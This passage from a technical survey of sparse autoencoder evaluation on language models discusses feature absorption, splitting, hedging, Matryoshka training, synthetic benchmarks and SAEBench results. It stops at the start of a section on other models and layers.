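The SAEBench version of the metric drops the deletion experiment and measures contributions to the probe's direction instead, so it works at every layer. On each token, it adds up how much of the letter's direction comes from the main latents ($M$) and how much comes from others ($A$). When the main latents supply less than the full amount in the model's activation, the token's score is

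$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. In the artificial example of partial absorption, the parent latent supplied 0.22 of its concept's direction and the child latent supplied the remaining 0.78. SAEBench would score that case 0.78, while the original procedure would score it 0 because the main latent was still weakly active.

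Karvonen and colleagues made this change because, in some dictionaries, most of the absorption they found by hand was partial or shared among several latents. But with their published settings, the new measure counts any other latent that adds even a little of the letter's direction as absorbing. Suppose the main latent supplies 0.9 of the direction and thirty unrelated latents add 0.01 each. The token gets an absorption score of 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, although the main latent is working almost normally. This error should be larger in dictionaries with more active latents.

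This weakness is unlikely to explain the results, which go in the opposite direction. Absorption was lower at higher L0. It increased as width rose from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka. ReLU SAEs had more absorption than any other type. P-annealing SAEs gradually change the sparsity penalty during training so that it behaves more like a count of active latents. They consistently absorbed less than Gated SAEs but recovered less of the model's loss, so the two metrics rank these types in opposite orders.

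The metrics disagree most clearly about width. Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated-explanation scores but worsened absorption for almost every dictionary type.

### Splitting, and why it is not always a fault

Feature splitting also happens as dictionaries grow. In the first-letter data, for example, one dictionary at Gemma's first layer has two latents for the letter L, one for lowercase "l" and the other for uppercase "L". A probe that uses both has an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe that uses only one, and each further latent adds less than 0.01.

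Splitting is easier for users to work around than absorption. After a split, someone who wants all L-words can combine two latents that are easy to find and describe, but after absorption they would need the main latent plus a long list of word-specific ones, with no rule for predicting which words are on the list. For this reason, and because some users will want the two cases apart, Chanin and colleagues don't regard splitting as necessarily a problem. Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned, because if "punctuation mark" splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer contains the general concept, which the model may use.

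The distinction between absorption and splitting depends partly on the threshold. In the snake example, adding the snake latent raises F1 from 0.89 for the S latent alone to 1. This increase is well over the 0.03 threshold, so the first-letter procedure would treat the snake latent as part of a split. Real words usually make up too small a share of a letter's tokens for this to happen, but a child concept that covers a large share of its parent could count as either absorption or splitting.

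If dictionaries of different widths divide the same concepts more or less finely, a wide enough dictionary might reach the final, correct list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that can't be divided further.

Bussmann and colleagues' first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They used eight dictionaries trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries. If a latent's direction was unlike any in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually reduced the reconstruction error, because it supplied information the smaller dictionary had missed. If its direction was close to an existing latent's, adding it usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented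 the same information twice. Replacing the old latents with their closest counterparts from the larger dictionary fixed this. It also lowered L0 on average, because the larger dictionary represented the same information more sparsely. They report that only about a third of the latents in a dictionary twice the size add information the smaller one missed.

Some of the replacement latents resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, like the latent for French legal text in the previous section. Combining concepts this way lowers L0, as absorption does, but doesn't require the concepts to form a hierarchy. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

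This is good evidence that wider dictionaries do not converge on one list, at least with the usual training objectives. It doesn't prove that no such list exists, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one does. They also sort latents into new and familiar using a similarity cutoff, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploring the data. Still, their advice to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task implies that rankings will depend on the test. Tests built on broad concepts will tend to favour dictionaries that still have broad latents, and tests built on narrow concepts will tend to favour wider ones.

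### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption can cause the opposite failure. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how a dictionary too narrow to represent two related concepts separately mixes them into one latent.

Take the snake example again, but with a dictionary that has a single latent, and let the encoder and decoder use the same direction. If that latent points exactly along the S direction, the only error is the missing snake direction on 2% of tokens, or 0.02. Now tilt the latent by an angle $\theta$ towards the snake direction. The average error becomes

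$$0.08\,\sin^2\theta + 0.02\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the new error on ordinary S-words, and the second is the remaining error on "snake". Their sum reaches its minimum of 0.0153 at a tilt of about 13 degrees. L0 is still 0.10, so the tilted latent beats the pure one on the frontier, and raising the sparsity penalty would not remove the tilt. The snake component of the tilted latent is 0.24 times the size of its S component. Chanin and colleagues measured a ratio of about a quarter when they trained a one-latent SAE on two concepts with the same overlap.

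The effect doesn't need a strict hierarchy. The SAE also mixed concepts that tend to occur together, unless the sparsity penalty was high. When the concepts tended not to occur together, it mixed in a negative amount of the second. When they were independent, the latent contained only the first concept, and the second leaked into the constant $b$.

One study measured hedging in language models by training an SAE, adding 64 new latents, and then continuing to train both the enlarged SAE and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had contained part of what the new ones now represent, their directions should shift away from that part, relative to the same latents in the copy. The hedging score is the size of this shift along the new latents' directions, minus its size along random directions. The score uses only directions because absorption changes which inputs activate a parent latent,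 but not the latent's direction.

The score rose steeply as width fell, especially at 4,096 latents and below, and was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. Sparsity mattered much less. Random directions may be too easy a baseline, since two training runs probably drift apart most along directions where activations vary a lot, and new latents tend to point along those. So the steep rise at narrow widths is better evidence than the small positive score at 65,536. The case examined by hand fits the explanation, since a new latent for CSS stylesheets in web pages took the largest component away from an existing latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used mostly to link to stylesheets.

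### What Matryoshka training costs

Matryoshka training discourages absorption by making a small inner set of latents reconstruct the activation alone. Suppose the inner set contains only the S latent. If that latent is active on "snake", the inner set misses only the snake direction, and its error is 0.02. If absorption makes the S latent inactive on "snake", the inner set misses both directions, and its error doubles to 0.04. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents by 0.02, but the extra error can now outweigh that reduction.

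Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. It also had the best scores on several other SAEBench metrics. But it explained 70% of the variance in activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

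Chanin and colleagues' hedging paper concludes that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, a less visible problem. In the example, the inner set is a dictionary with one latent, so its error would be lower still, at 0.0153, if the S latent tilted towards "snake". Small inner sets therefore hedge for the same reason that narrow dictionaries do. The direct evidence comes from an artificial model with one parent concept and three children. A standard SAE gave the parent latent's encoder negative amounts of the children, while a Matryoshka SAE with a heavily weighted inner set gave it positive amounts. When the inner set's loss was weighted at 0.25, the two errors nearly cancelled.

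Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries with five nested sets on Gemma 2 2B, giving each set's loss a fixed fraction of the next larger set's weight. With a fraction of 0.75, the innermost set's loss has about a third of the weight of the full dictionary's. Over ten training runs per setting, this fraction beat both ordinary BatchTopK and standard Matryoshka training on splitting, sparse probing and TPP, and its absorption score was still good. SCR scores were better with larger fractions. The researchers had expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing, and they don't fully explain why the two metrics disagree here.

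An intermediate weight does best on three scores, which is consistent with a trade-off between two failures, but the evidence is indirect because none of the scores measures hedging itself. The paper also shows that a single weight per set can't always cancel both errors, and suggests learning one for each latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another limit, which is that nesting doesn't guarantee that separate training runs, or runs at different sparsity levels, reuse the same valuable latents.

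### What first letters can't show

Almost all of these absorption figures come from 26 concepts, the first letters of tokens. First letters are convenient because the labels are exact and need no annotation, and because the hierarchy has no exceptions, since every "snake" token starts with S. Most pairs of concepts are related more loosely. When Chanin and colleagues let the child concept in their artificial model appear without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent weakened to 0.67 on shared inputs but did not switch off. Absorption of more loosely related concepts might therefore be milder than the letter figures suggest, and the original procedure would often miss this milder absorption.

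There is some evidence of absorption outside spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a small model that had learned from children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. This supports the idea that absorption is general, but they picked the example by hand, and it doesn't show how often absorption occurs.

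The SAEBench score also weights every token in the model's vocabulary equally, however often it appears in text. If common words are more likely to have their own latents, a latent could miss a considerably larger share of S-words in ordinary text than the score implies. The results may not carry over to other models either. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in the scores that use labelled concepts, including absorption. They suggest that small models may represent spelling and similar concepts too weakly for these tests to work.

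Matryoshka dictionaries may also show less absorption on letters than on other concepts. Their protection depends on the parent latent being in a smaller set than its children. A first letter is common enough for its latent to be in an inner set, but a rarer parent, such as "venomous animal", could end up in the outermost set with "viper" and "cobra". No inner set would then have to reconstruct the parent without its children, so the incentive to absorb would return. The absorption rate of 0.05 for letters is therefore weak evidence about rarer concepts.

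## Tests where the true features are known

Researchers know the right answers for spelling, but not for most of what a language model represents, so they can't directly check whether a dictionary has found the right latents or whether a score has picked the right dictionary. To get around this, some study small models trained on board games, where the position after every move is known. Others generate artificial activations from features they chose, without using a model.

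### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random games of Othello. Linear probes could read the board position from the models' activations. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

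Coverage starts from a catalogue of board properties, such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, the basic catalogue has 768 properties, one for each of 12 pieces on each of 64 squares. For each property, the researchers find the latent that detects it with the highest F1, then average these F1 scores across properties. Board reconstruction is more lenient. The researchers use 1,000 games to find latents that are at least 95% precise for some property. They then rebuild the positions in another 1,000 games, counting a property as present whenever one of its latents is active.

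The two scores treat feature splitting differently. Suppose four latents each detect a knight on f3 in a different quarter of the relevant positions, with no false alarms. The best of them has an F1 of 0.4, so coverage is low for this property, but the four together reconstruct it perfectly. Even when the true board state is known, the better score depends on whether a user needs one latent per property or can use several.

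P-annealing SAEs did about as well as Gated SAEs on both the new and older scores, and they take less compute to train. The paper warns that the new scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions, since coverage gives no credit for a latent that tracks something missing from the catalogue. Researchers know the true board position but not how the model divides it into features.

### Good reconstruction with few true features

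Artificial activations remove this doubt because the experimenter chooses all the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so each dictionary matched the true features in number and sparsity. For each true feature, they measured the cosine similarity between its direction and the nearest latent's, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

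In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. With BatchTopK, only 3 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 latents on every input, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. The result is still surprising, because the number of truly active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK can follow that variation while TopK can't.

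In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. So few features can explain this much variance partly because the most common 9% account for about 59% of all feature occurrences. Explained variance would rank the four types as equal, although TopK found about five times as many features as each of the others.

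### Training at the wrong L0

The L0 of these dictionaries matched the true L0, which nobody knows for a real network. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare dictionaries at several values. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that a dictionary with a lower L0 learns the wrong features.

A small example shows why. Take two features at right angles, A and B, both of strength one. A appears alone on 20% of inputs, B appears alone on 20%, and they appear together on 20%. The dictionary has a latent for each but can use only one per input. If the latents match A and B exactly, the dictionary misses one feature whenever both appear, so the average squared error is 0.20. If each latent tilts by an angle $\theta$ towards the other feature, the error becomes

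$$0.4\,\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This is smallest, about 0.117, at a tilt of 22.5 degrees. The formula has the same form as the one for hedging in a narrow dictionary, but here the cause is a low L0, not a shortage of latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on synthetic data with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, 11 of them active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all the features correctly. At 18, it mixed some features together but still learned many correct latents. At 5, every latent was a mixture. Features that tended to occur together appeared in each other's latents, and features that tended not to occur together appeared in each other's latents with a negative sign. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

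They also built the correct dictionary by hand and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one. At every L0 below 11, the trained dictionaries had lower error than the correct one, so anyone judging by the sparsity–reconstruction frontier would reject the correct dictionary. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent will move away from it even if training starts there. Wrong features learned at a low L0 can also persist after L0 rises. A dictionary whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones.

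Finding the right L0 in a real model requires a measure that doesn't depend on known features. The researchers use the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents, because latents that contain pieces of the same features are more similar. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at around 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

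This is good evidence that very sparse dictionaries lose something, since the probing tasks were not used to choose the overlap measure. The evidence for a single correct L0 is weaker. At Gemma's layer 5, overlap hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values. At layer 12, a dictionary with an L0 of 750 seemed too sparse for some latents and not sparse enough for others. The first-letter latents in the previous section, which came from a different type of SAE, worked best at an L0 of 25–100.

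### Adding hierarchy and correlation

The artificial data described so far lacks the hierarchies that produce absorption. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes them in a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. The hierarchies consist of 128 trees containing 10,880 of the features, with four children per parent and three levels below each root. A child can be active only when its parent is, only one of the four siblings can be active at once, and a child tends to be stronger when its parent is stronger. The benchmark also adds weak random correlations between features. Its dictionaries have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

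Since the features are known, the benchmark can measure recovery in two ways:

- Direction match pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity, and reports the average for those pairs.
- Firing match takes the true feature closest in direction to each latent and calculates the F1 of the latent as a detector of that feature. Two latents may share a feature.

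The ranking by recovery is nearly the reverse of the ranking by reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs best matched the directions and firing of the true features, with an F1 of up to 0.88, but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution from the activation before choosing the next. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs came between the two and were nearly equal.

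The researchers tested why matching pursuit reconstructs so well by changing the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and every other type of SAE explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but it recovered the true features less well. It seems to exploit accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations, without learning the features themselves. This is a reason to be suspicious of a new type of SAE whose main advantage is a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

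The overall ranking also held when the researchers varied the correlations, the feature frequencies and the depth of the trees. It changed when feature strengths became highly variable, and plain ReLU SAEs then had the best direction match. The researchers didn't test TopK, which did far better than Matryoshka in Korznikov's data, so it's unclear from the two studies which type recovers the most features.

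Linear probes trained on the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. The activations therefore contained the information in a form that a linear detector could read. The probes had the advantage of labels, though, and part of the gap comes from the width of the dictionaries, because training encourages an SAE with too few latents to mix features.

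### Checking the scores against the truth

Chanin used SynthSAEBench in his 2026 audit to test the scores themselves. He trained 35 SAEs on its data, five types at seven sparsity levels each, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. In the probing tasks, a probe predicts whether a certain feature, or a combination of two or three, is active. TPP uses groups of four sibling features in place of professions, and SCR uses pairs of features from different trees in place of profession and gender. Automated explanation needs text to describe and RAVEL needs a language model to edit, so neither could be tested this way.

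The best L0 depends on which of the two measures of truth is used. Firing match fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for four of the five types, and it peaked at an L0 of about 25–30 for Matryoshka. Direction match rose slightly or stayed level over the same range. A latent can have exactly the right direction and be active on every input where its feature is present, but also be active on an equal number of other inputs. Its direction match would then be 1, but its firing match would be only 0.67 because half of its activations are false alarms. These false alarms matter if the latent is used as a detector, but they may not matter for steering a model along its direction.

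Chanin therefore accepts a score if it tracks either measure. The table gives Spearman's rho between each score and the two measures across the 35 dictionaries. For TPP and SCR, Chanin treats deleting 10 latents as the standard setting.

| Score | Setting | Rho with direction match | Rho with firing match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing, single features | 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
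| Probing, combinations that include rarer features | 16 latents | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP | 10 deleted | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 deleted | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 deleted | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 deleted | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best. It follows direction match more closely than firing match, probably because the probe's threshold is fitted separately for each latent, so a latent that is active too often lowers its score only slightly. But it barely separates good dictionaries. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every dictionary, although direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

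At the standard setting, TPP was uncorrelated with direction match and had a strong negative correlation with firing match. At 500 deletions, it correlated fairly well with direction match. But Chanin also ran TPP on rare features that the dictionaries were too small to include, where a good metric should show no correlation. The correlation for these features at 500 deletions was +0.71, higher than for the features the dictionaries were meant to contain. TPP apparently responds to some kind of mixing between common and rare features.

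SCR's correlation with dictionary quality is clearly positive at 10 deletions but becomes negative as the number of deletions grows. Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, whose latents have the directions of the 4,096 most common features and are active exactly when those features are. Even at 10 deletions, SCR ranked this dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The SCR figures come from three runs with only 9 to 12 feature pairs each. They also depend on the batch size used to train the probes. In one run, which included the perfect dictionary and some deliberately damaged ones, raising the batch size from 16 to 64 cut SCR's correlation with direction match from +0.79 to +0.54.

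Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data. At 10 deletions, SCR's correlation with direction match was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, but −0.10 when features were 1.5 times as common. He considers the gap too large to be sampling noise, but each variant had only five trained dictionaries, so neither number is reliable alone. On these two variants, sparse probing scores for features missing from the dictionaries correlated with direction match at about +0.7, compared with +0.23 on the original data. When missing features are common enough, a probe can detect them through latents for related features, so a high probing score does not prove that a dictionary has a latent for the concept.

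### How closely synthetic data resembles a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is realistic enough to be useful because it reproduces patterns seen in real models. In both synthetic data and real models, Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern, and SAEs do worse than supervised probes. The argument is partly circular if used to judge scores, because some of this evidence comes from SAEBench results, and Chanin then uses the synthetic data to decide which SAEBench scores to trust. The comparison with supervised probes is less affected by this problem because it doesn't depend on TPP or SCR.

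They also present the benchmark as a best case. The artificial data is built exactly as SAEs assume, by adding directions together, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that adding correlations to their independent features would only make the task harder. Both arguments are reasonable about linearity and correlation. But difficulty also depends on how tightly the features are packed, and the experimenter has to choose that without knowing the value for a real model.

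A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose an encoder knows every true direction and measures how far an activation extends along each one. A feature that is active with strength one gives a reading of about 1. An inactive feature should give 0, but it overlaps slightly with each of the active ones. If $k$ features of equal strength are active in $D$ dimensions and their directions are random, these overlaps add up to noise with a standard deviation of about

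$$\sqrt{k/D}$$

In Korznikov's data, this is $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45. About 1.3% of the inactive features, or around 40, will then give a reading above 1, which is twice the number of active features. The table gives the same calculation for the other set-ups and for Gemma 2 2B, assuming 100 active features and two guesses at the total number of features. The 50 features in *Sparse but Wrong* are exactly at right angles to each other, so they produce no noise.

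| Data | Features | Dimensions | Active | Inactive features with a reading above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Wrong* | 50 | 100 | 11 | 0 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | fewer than 1 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | about 40 |
| Gemma 2 2B, if it has a million features | 1,000,000 | 2,304 | 100 | about 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, if it has a billion features | 1,000,000,000 | 2,304 | 100 | about 800 |

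This may be why BatchTopK learned every feature at the true L0 in one study and almost none in another. It can't be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered nearly all the features from the more crowded data. But it means that SynthSAEBench resembles Gemma if Gemma has about a million features and is much too easy if Gemma has a billion. The SynthSAEBench paper compares its crowding to that of a billion features in a model of Gemma's size, but it measures crowding by the overlap between each feature and its nearest neighbour. As the number of features increases, that overlap grows very slowly, while the number of false readings grows in direct proportion.

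Real features may also not be arranged at random. A network could place related concepts close together, or put concepts that often occur together at wider angles to limit interference, and such arrangements could make recovery easier or harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that language models represent some concepts as circles, which no single direction can capture. Direction match and firing match have no obvious meaning for such concepts, and a dictionary that represents a circle with several latents could be useful even though there is no single true feature to match.

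## SAEBench: more than 200 dictionaries ranked on eight measures

Synthetic data can show whether a dictionary has found the right features, but it may not resemble a real language model closely enough for the result to carry over. For SAEBench (ICML 2025), Karvonen and colleagues instead trained many dictionaries on a real model, computed every available score for each one, and checked whether the scores agreed. SAEBench gives the most direct evidence on whether a dictionary's place on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier predicts its scores on other measures.

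### How the comparison works

SAEBench compares seven types of SAE: ReLU, p-annealing, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The Matryoshka SAEs choose their active latents by the BatchTopK rule, so a difference between those two types should come from the nested training loss. Karvonen and colleagues trained each type on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six target L0 values between 20 and 640, which makes more than 200 dictionaries. The types that use a penalty can't hit an L0 target exactly, so the actual values run from about 20 to 1,000.

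SAEBench trained every dictionary on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. This is its main advantage over earlier comparisons, which often set a new type of dictionary against public ones that other people trained on different text for a different length of time.

The eight scores are loss recovered, automated explanation, sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and unlearning. Computing all eight takes about 110 minutes for a dictionary with 16,000 latents on one consumer graphics card. The main results come from the 65,000-latent dictionaries on Gemma, where the dictionary types differ most clearly.

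### What the frontier predicts

Karvonen and colleagues draw the frontier by plotting loss recovered against L0. At L0 values below 100, the types come out in this order, from best to worst:

1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka
6. P-annealing
7. ReLU

Between 100 and 500 most of the gaps close, and only p-annealing and ReLU stay clearly behind. The table shows which type leads on each score at the L0 values researchers usually choose, and which L0 suits each score best.

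| Score | Leading type | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered (the frontier) | BatchTopK | High |
| Automated explanation | None singled out | Low |
| One-latent probing | Matryoshka, or close to it | Moderate |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | High |
| SCR | Matryoshka | 20–200 |
| TPP | Matryoshka | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | Above 400 |
| Unlearning | None singled out | None reported |

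Matryoshka ranks fifth on the frontier and first on at least four of the other seven scores. On SCR and absorption it beats the other types by 30–40%. The paper counts probing as a fifth win, but Karvonen and colleagues called Matryoshka only "near best" there in their post announcing the results.

ReLU comes last on loss recovered, and all the other types also beat it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, so a researcher who used the frontier to rule out ReLU would usually have been right. But using the frontier to pick the best type would have meant choosing BatchTopK and missing Matryoshka.

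A rank correlation could hide this mistake. Suppose Matryoshka moved from fifth to first and the other six types kept their order. Only 4 of the 21 pairs would change places, so tau would be (17 − 4)/21, or 0.62, and the frontier would look like a fairly good predictor even though it ranked the wrong type first. In fact, the order of the other types is uncertain, because Karvonen and colleagues often found TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing hard to tell apart on the newer scores.

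There are two reversals besides Matryoshka. Gated SAEs beat p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but lose to them on absorption, as the earlier absorption results showed. ReLU, last on the frontier, gives the best one-latent probing scores when it has 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. This may be because SAEBench averages each latent's value over all the tokens in a text before training the probe. A latent that is weakly active on many tokens could then give a steadier signal than one that is strongly active on a few, and ReLU dictionaries with a high L0 should have more of these weakly active latents. If so, ReLU's win applies to classifying whole texts and might not hold for classifying single tokens.

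The design of SCR and TPP also helps explain why the frontier predicts them poorly. Both tests rebuild the activation from the dictionary, delete some latents, and then add back the part of the original activation that the dictionary failed to capture. A dictionary that captures 70% of the variance is therefore not directly penalized compared with one that captures 75%. The scores depend on whether the concept under test sits in a few latents of its own. RAVEL leaves out the uncaptured part because adding it back often lowered the scores by about 0.02.

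### A ranking that changed between releases

Training quality can also cause differences between types. The first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, found that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer types. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that optimising the frontier had led the field to TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, which made absorption significantly worse.

The second version of SAEBench, three months later, replaced the ReLU training method with a newer one from Anthropic, and ReLU dictionaries then had the most absorption of any type. SAEBench suggests that they absorbed less in the first version because many of their latents were dead (never activated). This explanation fits the width results, since a dictionary full of dead latents is in effect a narrow one, and narrow dictionaries absorb less.

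The measurement changed as well. The December post counted a latent as absorbing only if it supplied at least 40% of the first-letter direction, while the paper sets no minimum, so the new training method may not explain the whole reversal. Either way, the most striking early example of the frontier misleading researchers depended on a badly trained baseline. The Matryoshka result is safer because all seven types in the second version had standardized training settings, but some type might still do better with settings of its own.

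### No single L0 suits every score

In 2024, Gao and colleagues had already found that metrics conflicted over L0 when they scored TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 Small by several measures besides reconstruction.

For probing, they collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, tried every latent as a one-variable classifier for each task, and kept the best. For explanations, they used a cheap automatic method that describes a latent as a set of short token patterns, some with wildcards, and then checked how precisely and completely the patterns predicted where the latent was active. They also measured how focused a latent's effects are. They deleted the latent and recorded the change $\delta_j$ in the model's score for each possible next token, then computed

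$$\frac{\left(\sum_j |\delta_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

which is the effective number of tokens affected. If three tokens change by 1 each, this is 9/3 = 3. If one token changes by 3 and the rest stay the same, it is 9/9 = 1.

Raising L0 made the explanations worse, but it improved probing and made the effects of deletion more focused. Deleting a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible tokens, compared with 60% for deleting a single neuron. These trends did not hold at an L0 of 512, which is close to the 768 neurons in the activation. Many latents are then active on a large share of all tokens, and the explanation score can be misleadingly good. Dictionaries with 2,048 latents at this L0 were easy to explain, because a pattern that matches nearly everything describes a latent that is nearly always active.

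SAEBench found a similar conflict on Gemma with different tools. Its automated explanations often scored better at low L0, while loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and TPP improved at higher L0, and probing and SCR did best in between. Two teams with different models and scoring methods agree about explanations, which is fairly good evidence that the preference for low L0 does not come from one method. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise, although several scores, including RAVEL and TPP, are best at a higher L0.

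The disagreement between SCR and TPP is harder to explain because they are based on the same idea. SCR scores are generally highest at an L0 of 20–200, while TPP scores are highest above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse dictionaries have to represent several concepts with each active latent, so deleting a latent damages concepts that the test should leave alone. But this ought to lower SCR scores too. One difference that might matter is that SCR selects the latents with the largest effect in either direction, while TPP selects only those that push a probe towards its class. Chanin's tests on synthetic data give separate reasons to doubt both scores at their usual settings.

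The ranking of dictionary types also depends on the L0 at which they are compared. Matryoshka leads on RAVEL and TPP at L0 values of 40–200 but often loses its advantage above 200, and both scores peak above 400. Comparing each type at its own best L0 for TPP might produce a different winner than comparing them all at an L0 of 80. Either comparison can be reasonable, depending on how the dictionary will be used. A low L0 matters in itself if people will read the active latents on each token, so the comparison at 80 is the useful one for them, but there is less reason to keep L0 low if a program will delete latents automatically.

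### Wider dictionaries

Gao and colleagues found that more latents generally improved all of their measures. SAEBench found the same for the two scores closest to theirs, loss recovered and automated explanation, but not for absorption, as described earlier. With the number of deletions held fixed, SCR also fell as width grew for most dictionary types, though it generally improved for Matryoshka dictionaries.

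Gao and colleagues correctly concluded that bigger dictionaries are better on the properties they measured, but new measures of other properties reversed that conclusion. They did not test whether deleting a latent removes one concept and leaves a related one intact.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the lower scores of wider dictionaries to feature splitting. If a wider dictionary splits "female" into a dozen narrower latents, for example, deleting a fixed number of latents removes less of the concept. Matryoshka's inner sets have to keep the broad latents, which would explain why it avoids the decline. The researchers also considered whether the cause was simply that 20 deletions are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but when they varied the number of deletions from 5 to 500, the other types still generally scored worse at larger sizes.

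In the breakdown by number of deletions, ReLU's SCR score improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, as Matryoshka's did, but from a much lower level. The main text therefore slightly overstates the difference when it describes Matryoshka as the only type whose disentanglement improves with width.

Training length may also explain part of the fall in scores. All widths were trained on the same 500 million tokens, but Gao and colleagues estimated that on GPT-2 the number of tokens needed for full training grows as width to the power 0.6. By that rule, a dictionary with 16 times as many latents needs about five times as many tokens, so the widest SAEBench dictionaries may be less fully trained than the narrowest. This could explain part of the fall in SCR. It is unlikely to explain the rise in absorption, because Karvonen and colleagues report that absorption increases during training, so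 more training would probably have widened that gap.

The same trends appear in Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries have up to a million latents on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Wider dictionaries scored better on loss recovered and automated explanation but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. All the Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU, so they extend the width result to a much larger scale but can't show whether Matryoshka's advantage continues there.

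### Other models and other layers

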